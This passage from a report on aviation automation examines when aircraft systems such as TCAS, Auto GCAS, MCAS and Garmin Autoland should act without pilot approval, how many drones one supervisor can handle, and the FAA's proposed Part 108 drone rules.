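| The aircraft has done as much as a normal response would allow | 55.0% | 53.7% |

The first standard is unfair when applied at eight seconds, because a pilot could respond exactly as expected and still fail. International guidance allows a pilot five seconds to react and assumes an acceleration of 0.25 g, which changes the vertical speed by about 483 feet per minute each second. A level aircraft that has to climb at 1,500 feet per minute therefore needs 5 + 1,500/483, or about 8.1 seconds, to reach that rate.

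The second standard allows for this and also identifies weak responses. At eight seconds, another 31.4% of pilots were moving in the right direction but too slowly or not far enough. Including those who complied, about 86% were doing at least part of what the advisory required. Advisories to climb or descend had the lowest rates of correct response, at most 33% under either standard.

Pilots report a smaller problem than the radar figures show. In the *TCAS RA Survey*, which covered five years ending in 2017, about 15% of pilots who had experienced an advisory said their crew had not followed at least one as commanded. This is a percentage of pilots rather than advisories, so the two sources aren't directly comparable. Pilots may also remember a weak response as compliance.

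The radar study did not investigate why crews failed to comply, and it could not show how much danger resulted. Many advisories only require an aircraft to level off, sometimes when controllers have already separated the traffic correctly. Still, correct responses increased the vertical distance between aircraft, so the poor compliance rates matter. Airbus now offers a function that uses the autopilot and flight guidance to help crews follow advisories.

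### A fighter that pulls itself up

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), fitted to US F-16 fighters since 2014, takes control without waiting for the pilot. It combines the aircraft's GPS position with a digital map of the terrain. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity, a manoeuvre simple enough for a pilot to recognise. It returns control at a safe height, according to Asia Times. Defence Blog reports that the pilot can override it.

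The system's designers had to stop it from interfering with pilots who were flying low on purpose. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (Hobbs and Li, 2023) lists its priorities, in order, as "do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions". It therefore acts only after the point at which a pilot would normally have pulled up. Waiting reduces unnecessary activations, which matter because pilots may switch off a system that annoys them. One pilot in an earlier study thought a single mistake would be enough to cause this. Waiting also leaves a pilot very little time to overrule a wrong activation.

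Hobbs and Li credit the system with saving 13 pilots in 12 aircraft. One of these pilots had passed out during a training manoeuvre, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor*, so a system that needed the pilot's approval would not have saved them. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* attributes 75% of F-16 fatalities to pilots flying working aircraft into the ground and estimates that the system can prevent 98% of these accidents.

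Air Combat Command reports 1,670 automatic pull-ups in flight tests without a failure. If the tests were independent and typical of real use, they would rule out a failure rate above about 1 in 560 with 95% confidence (roughly three divided by 1,670). That limit is good for a system that acts when a crash is otherwise almost certain, but it wouldn't be nearly good enough for one that acts on every flight.

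### Landing without the pilot

Garmin's Autoland, which regulators first approved for a light aircraft in 2020, can take over for much longer. A passenger can start it with a button if the pilot collapses, or it can start by itself if the pilot stops responding. It chooses an airport using factors such as weather, runway length and fuel, then flies there, lands and stops on the runway.

It also uses screens and a recorded voice to inform passengers that the aircraft is landing itself, where it is going, and how long it will take. It radios controllers the destination and expected landing time in a synthetic voice, so they can clear other traffic out of the way. A pilot who recovers can cancel the landing with the ordinary autopilot disconnect button, and anyone aboard can start it again.

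Garmin announced the first complete use of Autoland in a real emergency on 20 December 2025, when a Beechcraft King Air landed near Denver. The operator said the aircraft had lost cabin pressure with two pilots and no passengers aboard. Autoland activated automatically, and the pilots, who were conscious and wearing oxygen masks, chose to leave it on.

The automated radio message wrongly reported that the pilot was incapacitated. Controllers could still give the aircraft priority, but they were misinformed about who was available to help. The landing shows that the system can work in an emergency, though not that it saved the crew, who might well have landed safely themselves.

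### Time, information and the effect of overriding

The next table compares the cases. For Auto GCAS it describes a typical activation.

| Case | Time available | Information given | Means of override | Would overriding have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lion Air 610 | Several minutes, with about 5 seconds between a correction and the next movement | Stall warning and conflicting instruments; nothing about MCAS | Trim switches; cutout switches | Yes, as the previous crew showed |
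| Ethiopian 302 | A few minutes | Similar alerts, plus the earlier FAA directive | Trim switches; cutout switches | Probably, if the crew had restored the trim before using the cutout |
| Qantas 72 | 2 minutes before the first dive; under 2 seconds once it began | Many false warnings; nothing about a possible dive | Sidestick, after a delay; switching off the faulty data | The sidestick, very little; switching off the data beforehand, probably |
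| Überlingen, Tupolev | About 35 seconds after the advisory | Contradictory orders from TCAS and the controller | Flying a different manoeuvre | No; disregarding TCAS led to the collision |
| Auto GCAS | Very little | A simple, recognisable pull-up | Pilot override | Only if the activation was wrong |
| Autoland, December 2025 | Minutes | Spoken and displayed messages | Autopilot disconnect | No clear need, since the aircraft landed safely |

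More time didn't reliably make an override easier. The Lion Air crew had far longer than the Tupolev crew, but spent much of it repeatedly undoing the same movement. They needed to know that the cutout switches would stop it.

### What accident records leave out

Investigators usually study flights that ended badly. The successful override on the earlier Lion Air flight became famous only because the same aircraft crashed on its next flight. If 95 of 100 crews disconnected a faulty system in time, investigators who examined only the five crashes would see no successful overrides and might conclude that pilots can't handle the fault.

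The same bias can make automation look worse than it is. A stall protection that works may leave only a few seconds of recorded data, while one false activation over the Indian Ocean led to a report of about 300 pages. A comparison of hard and soft limits based on accident reports will therefore include the injuries that a protection caused but leave out most of those it prevented.

Auto GCAS has nearly the opposite problem, because the US Air Force publicises the pilots the system saved, while unnecessary pull-ups rarely make the news. Counting a save also requires judging whether the pilot would otherwise have crashed. These judgments are more believable than most because the system waits longer to pull up than a pilot normally would, and in some cases the pilot was unconscious.

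Data on every event help correct the skewed picture that accidents alone give. *What's Going On Up There?* (Drozdowski and Michalski, 2020) points out that pilots' responses to TCAS are usually assessed only after serious incidents. Its radar data show an advisory about once every 6,567 flight hours, and crews flew many of these badly without an accident. Disregarding TCAS is fatal less often than Überlingen alone might suggest. It is dangerous mainly in the rare encounters where the aircraft really are going to collide, but a crew can't tell in time which encounters those are.

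### Who should have the last word

The strongest reason to leave the human with final authority is that a machine acting on false data can behave consistently and still be wrong. MCAS responded to its faulty sensor as Boeing had designed it to, and the crew that survived did so by shutting it off. A pilot can also use information that the designers never connected to the system, such as the view outside or the feel of the aircraft. And if the law holds a captain responsible for a flight, it seems unfair to remove the captain's power to stop what the aircraft is doing.

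The opposing argument is that preserving human authority could lead to deaths when there is no time to correct a wrong override. In the last few seconds before an accident, pilots may be unconscious, startled or looking at the wrong instrument, and in the TCAS data, many respond poorly even to a direct instruction. A crew can also overrule a correct machine for an understandable reason, as the Tupolev crew did.

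Whether an override saves more lives than it costs depends on how often each side is wrong. Let q be the share of activations that are false, a the chance that a pilot cancels a false one in time, and b the chance that a pilot cancels a correct one by mistake. If both errors are equally harmful, the override is worth having when

q × a > (1 − q) × b

Suppose one activation in 1,000 is false, and pilots stop half of the false activations but mistakenly cancel 1% of the correct ones. The left side is then 0.0005 and the right side about 0.01, so the override does about 20 times as much harm as good. If one activation in ten is false, the left side rises to 0.05 and the right side falls to 0.009, and pilots should clearly have the override. MCAS's rate of false activations was near one in ten or higher, because airline pilots seldom fly by hand at the high angles of attack it was meant for,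 while one failed sensor could set it off repeatedly.

In much of this dispute, systems that act without the pilot's permission are confused with systems that the pilot cannot override. There is strong evidence for letting a system act without permission when the pilot has only seconds, but much weaker evidence for preventing an override, since even Auto GCAS, the best example of a machine taking over, lets the pilot override it. Removing the override might be justified for a brief manoeuvre with very few false activations and independent checks on its data, but the designer would have to show that mistaken overrides were the greater danger. The Qantas dives are a reason to doubt such a demonstration, because three data sources and extensive testing had not revealed the flaw.

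A pilot who refuses a TCAS advisory also endangers the people in the other aircraft, so the rules ask pilots to give up their discretion but leave them in control. *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories* (Pritchett and Fleming, 2013) suggests that automating the response wouldn't entirely solve the problem. In its experiment, an automatic response increased full compliance overall but greatly reduced compliance with "crossing climbs", in which the aircraft has to climb through the other one's altitude. Pilots may have intervened because the manoeuvre seemed to take them toward the danger. Training improved compliance, but changing the traffic display made no significant difference. The explanation for a correct manoeuvre that looks wrong probably has to come before the flight, because the crew has only half a minute to act.

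## One supervisor for many aircraft

The crews in those accidents were aboard and following the flight, but a fleet supervisor may not have looked at a particular aircraft since take-off. At Level 3A, EASA expects the supervisor to watch the operation as a whole and override a decision only after an alert.

The main reason to have one person supervise many aircraft is cost. *Autonomous Advanced Aerial Mobility* (Mishra and Palanisamy, 2023) points out that paying one pilot per aircraft would make large drone and air taxi fleets too expensive. The job also needs different skills. *Personnel Selection, Roles, and Training for sUAS* (Scheff, Sadler and colleagues, 2025), a NASA memorandum on small drones, lists managing workload and coordinating a crew alongside technical expertise.

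### How many aircraft one person can handle

Olsen and Goodrich (2003), in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed a simple estimate called fan-out. Suppose an aircraft flies for N minutes on average before it needs help, and each intervention takes I minutes. Each aircraft then goes through a cycle of N + I minutes and occupies the supervisor for I of them. The number of aircraft that fit into one cycle is

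F = (N + I) / I = N/I + 1

The "plus one" is the aircraft that the supervisor is helping while the others fly unattended.

If cargo flights each need three minutes of help after an average of 57 minutes on their own, one supervisor's fan-out is 57/3 + 1, or 20 aircraft. But helping 20 aircraft would take all of the supervisor's time, and some aircraft would have to wait unless their alerts came exactly three minutes apart.

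Mary Cummings and colleagues therefore added waiting time. An aircraft may wait because the supervisor is busy with another one, or because the supervisor hasn't noticed that it needs help. If W is the average wait, the estimate becomes

F = N / (I + W) + 1

With an average wait of three minutes, the supervisor can handle 57/6 + 1, or about ten aircraft. A designer can't choose W freely, because a larger fleet produces longer queues. In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell (2008) found in a simulation that waiting reduced predicted capacity by up to 67%. Even when the automation needed a person only for exceptions, capacity fell by 36%, because supervisors were slow to notice problems.

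With ten aircraft, the supervisor in this example spends only 30 minutes of each hour on interventions. Even so, if alerts arrive at random, a new one will come in during more than a third of the interventions.

Alerts on different aircraft also tend to share a cause. Suppose six of the ten flights are heading for Hamburg when it closes, and each can still reach Berlin for another eight minutes. The supervisor finishes with the first flight after three minutes and the second after six. The third takes until the ninth minute, so it and the three remaining flights can no longer reach Berlin. If the other four aircraft need their usual help later in the hour, the supervisor still works for 30 minutes of that hour, so the average workload is the same as in an hour when nothing went wrong.

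### Two experiments with drone fleets

*OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (Adams, Sanchez and colleagues, 2024) tested six pilots who supervise deliveries for the drone company Wing. The pilots used Wing's display and a simulator of its highly automated drones. The researchers estimated workload from heart rate, breathing, eye movements and other signals, and counted estimates of 60 or higher as overload.

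| Launch sites | Average drones in flight | Estimated workload (0–100) | Awareness questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 27 | 28.5 | 93% |
| 24 | 31 | 29.4 | 93% |
| 24 | 76 | 29.2 | 96% |

The number of drones peaked at 96, and workload hardly changed. A computer model adapted for the study predicted overload in every condition, so such models can be badly wrong about automated fleets.

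Adams and colleagues conclude that the results "debunk" the theory that more aircraft harm a pilot's performance. A narrower conclusion seems safer, because the drones flew their deliveries without help and the scripted events were nearby crewed aircraft and bad weather rather than faults in individual drones. N was close to infinite in the fan-out formula, so the formula also predicts that extra drones would add little work. Every pilot also supervised the largest fleet in the second session, when practice could have hidden some of the added difficulty.

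The awareness scores are less impressive than they look. Two of the three recurring questions asked whether the pilot expected to change the system's status or expected its operability to change in the next few minutes. A pilot who always answered "no" would have been right ten times out of twelve without looking at the screen.

The only event that required action came late in each session, when the weather report changed to conditions in which the pilot had to pause deliveries. No alert sounded. In the first session, four of the six pilots had not paused deliveries about two minutes after the change, and three still had not after more than five minutes. The pilots had directed about half of their glances at the traffic display and only 3% at the weather report. They did better in the second session, probably because they had learned what to expect. The sample is small, but the result suggests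 that a supervisor with plenty of spare capacity can still miss the one change that requires action.

Fleet size had a clearer effect in *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026). Six professional drone pilots wore mixed reality headsets and supervised 5, 10 or 15 simulated drones inspecting buildings. They could watch the drones on a miniature three-dimensional map, edit their routes or fly one by hand. The pilots maintained their situation awareness, as measured by SAGAT questions, with 5 to 10 drones. With more, they stopped following the fleet and mostly reacted to problems.

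Fifteen inspection drones were therefore harder to supervise than 76 delivery drones, at least by these measures. Inspection drones fly close to walls and may need a new route or a closer look, while delivery drones need almost nothing from the supervisor. A regulator that set the same maximum fleet size for both would be too strict with one or too lenient with the other. Neither study described the drones' automation as machine learning, so the results don't show how well supervisors would understand a learned model's mistakes.

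### Several supervisors sharing a fleet

One way to handle alerts that coincide is to have several people share the aircraft, which engineers call m:N operation (m people and N aircraft). The m:N Working Group's *Meeting Summary* (2025) describes a plan from NASA's Langley Research Center in which a supervisor hands over "unhealthy" aircraft so that one person can concentrate on them.

In the Hamburg example, three supervisors could each handle two flights in six minutes, and all six flights could still reach Berlin. But if every handover adds a minute while the new supervisor learns about the flight, a supervisor who receives two flights needs eight minutes and has no margin left. Sharing works best when handovers are quick and everyone knows who is responsible for which aircraft. A EUROCONTROL representative told the working group that some operations became more confusing when a second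 operator joined, because the roles were less clearly defined.

Regulators accept far fewer drones per operator than the Wing experiment used. In Europe, one operator typically supervises four drones, though some supervise ten beyond visual line of sight. In New Zealand, the maximum for crop spraying is three. European regulators base the limit on expected workload, including when things go wrong, which is sensible because the average is so uninformative. At the other extreme, two pilots flew 600 drones in a European light show, with four observers and a project manager.

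Adams told the same meeting that communication affected workload and performance more than the number of aircraft did. The Wing pilots didn't have to speak to staff at the launch sites during the experiment. A supervisor of cargo flights would have to coordinate each diversion with air traffic control, so results from delivery drones probably overstate how many cargo flights one person could handle.

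### What a supervisor can do from the ground

Wing's pilots have essentially two commands. They can pause the system, which stops further drones from leaving, or tell drones to land immediately, which they do very rarely. They don't assign orders or fly the deliveries. The system doesn't fit EASA's grades neatly, because these pilots can intervene without waiting for an alert, as at Level 2, but can change very little.

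The table lists the main commands that a fleet system might offer.

| Command | Effect | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | No more aircraft depart | Aircraft already in the air carry on |
| Reroute | The aircraft follows a new path | The supervisor must know about obstacles, traffic and weather |
| Return | The aircraft flies back to base | It needs enough energy and a safe way back |
| Land now | The aircraft comes down at once | There may be people or traffic below |
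| Terminate | The flight ends deliberately, usually with the loss of the aircraft | Unacceptable with passengers aboard |

Pausing deliveries is a good response to a storm an hour away. If the storm has already reached 76 flying drones, pausing only keeps more drones from joining them. The 76 finish their deliveries and return unless the supervisor orders them to land.

According to Mishra and Palanisamy, the Chinese company EHang was the first maker of electric vertical take-off aircraft to receive a type certificate for an autonomous model, the EH216-S. An uncrewed air taxi like this has fewer safe ways to stop. Termination is not an option, and an immediate landing requires a clear site large enough for the aircraft. The most useful command would often be to divert, so the supervisor, like the crew considering Hanover, would need to know whether the landing site had space.

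None of these commands works if the data link fails. NASA's *PAAV Concept Document*, which covers operations with several aircraft per operator, includes procedures for a lost link and automatic hazard avoidance while the link is down. The aircraft has to follow a plan that somebody chose earlier, so the supervisor's last chance to change that plan may come before any sign of trouble.

### The proposed American rules

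American delivery companies currently supervise drone fleets under rules written for other kinds of flying, with waivers or exemptions. The FAA's proposed Part 108 would create standard rules for drones that fly beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS), too far away for the operator to see them. According to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, the rules would cover deliveries, farming, surveying and some other uses, mostly at or below 400 feet.

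The FAA published its proposed rule in August 2025 and sent a final version to the White House for review on 10 July 2026. The FAA missed Congress's 7 December deadline, and the rule was still under review the next day, as Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule*. The final text was not public when the FAA submitted it, according to Harrison (2026) in *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*, so its limits on manual control may differ from those in the proposal.

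The proposal replaces the traditional remote pilot with two roles. An operations supervisor is responsible for overall safety and adequate staff training, while flight coordinators oversee the aircraft and intervene when necessary. Neither needs a pilot certificate, but the company must train its staff and make sure they are fit for duty (DLA Piper, 2025). The FAA argues that the industry has come "to rely on technology rather than human interaction or intervention" for safe flight (quoted in DroneXL, 2025).

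Flight coordinators would work through a simplified interface rather than fly the drone by hand. A counterproposal in DroneXL (2025) would keep most of Part 108 but add a category for low-risk flights, in which a certified pilot uses a standard controller or a simple programmed route. Drone U, a training company, wants pilots or supervisors to keep a manual override for degraded conditions (*Part 108*). DroneUp, a drone operator, opposes removing the remote pilot because it considers "flight coordinator" too vague a term for a safety-critical job.

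These critics have different concerns. A certificate shows that a supervisor has learned about weather, airspace and emergencies, and that knowledge is useful even if the supervisor's only command is "pause". Manual control helps only if the supervisor can see enough to fly safely and has time to do so. The FAA could require more training without giving coordinators manual control.

The proposal would also require crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position to give way to drones in some places, according to *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026). The traffic display that Wing's pilots watched relies on these broadcasts, so a supervisor with only that display could not spot a small aircraft without a transmitter, no matter how many commands the software offered. The FAA reopened comments on this part of the proposal in January 2026.

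### What an alert has to contain

An alert for a pilot can be short because the pilot already knows where the aircraft is and what it is doing. A fleet supervisor has to learn this from the alert. "Low battery, drone 48" gives the cause but leaves the supervisor to look up everything else. A more useful alert would be: "Drone 48, over the river, low battery. Returning to base, but headwind will leave it 400 metres short. Car park below route is clear. Choose a landing site within 90 seconds, or it will land at the riverbank."

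This covers all three stages of situation awareness and also gives the time left and the result of doing nothing. With those two facts, a supervisor who receives several alerts can deal with the most urgent first, or leave one alone because the drone's own plan is acceptable. Without a deadline, the supervisor would naturally handle alerts in the order they arrive, which could be wrong.

Alerts with a common cause should appear together. When Hamburg closes, one message could list all six flights and the time each has left to reach Berlin. The supervisor could then divert them with one decision instead of six, which would remove most of the queue. But an "accept all" button might send all six to Hanover, so the message would also need to show how many spaces each airport has left.

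The display should keep the rest of the fleet visible when the pilot selects one drone. An early version of FleetScape automatically turned to the selected drone, zoomed in and followed it. This was quick, but pilots lost track of the wider mission, so Xu and colleagues switched to a gentler zoom with a marker above the drone. They also added a list of the whole fleet's status and sounds for important events, because pilots found that the three-dimensional map alone was not enough.

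Better wording can't help if no alert appears. The Wing pilots had the new weather report on their screens, and a sound or a coloured border might have made them look. A developer could easily add either one for weather limits already in the manual. For dangers that nobody has listed, supervisors would have to check the fleet regularly, even though Level 3A is designed to let them wait for alerts.

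### Whether a few commands amount to an override

Critics can reasonably argue that the supervisor in such systems has little practical ability to override, even though the company can say after an incident that a human was in charge. The supervisor doesn't follow individual flights, is alerted only to problems the developer anticipated, and can give only the commands the developer chose. If a drone does something dangerous without triggering an alert, the supervisor may first learn of it from a news report.

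The m:N Working Group discussed this risk as the "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a system they barely control. Regulators on its panel said accountability stays with whoever put the aircraft in the air and with the business operating it. This is clear enough for a small company whose owner launches the drones, but less so for a fleet, where software may launch hundreds of flights during one supervisor's shift.

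The best reply is that manual flying would usually be worse. A supervisor who takes over a drone has to work out its position, heading and surroundings through a camera, and cannot watch the other aircraft in the meantime. If flying one cargo aircraft by hand took 15 minutes instead of three, fan-out in the earlier example would fall from 20 to fewer than five, before counting any waiting. FleetScape allows manual control of only one drone at a time, while the others must continue, hold position or return by themselves.

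If the list of commands is short, the developer can also test each one in wind, with a weak battery or near other traffic, which would be impossible for every joystick movement a hurried person might make. The supervisor only needs to recognise that the flight shouldn't continue, which is easier than working out how to fly it. The crew that survived the MCAS fault on the 737 MAX also relied on a simple action, switching the system off, though they then had to fly the aircraft themselves.

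This reply is convincing for small delivery drones, which can usually stop departing, return or land without putting anyone aboard at risk. It is weaker for cargo aircraft and air taxis, which have to keep flying until they reach a suitable place to land. Telling one of them to return or land means choosing an airport or landing pad, and a supervisor without good information could choose as badly as the software.

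A regulator could judge whether an override would work in practice by checking that the supervisor and the aircraft can respond in time to each foreseeable hazard, even when several aircraft need help at once. A "pause" command would be adequate if a storm were forecast to arrive after the last drone had landed, but not if the storm were already over the fleet. In that case, "land now" would also fail if the supervisor took five minutes to notice the weather report.
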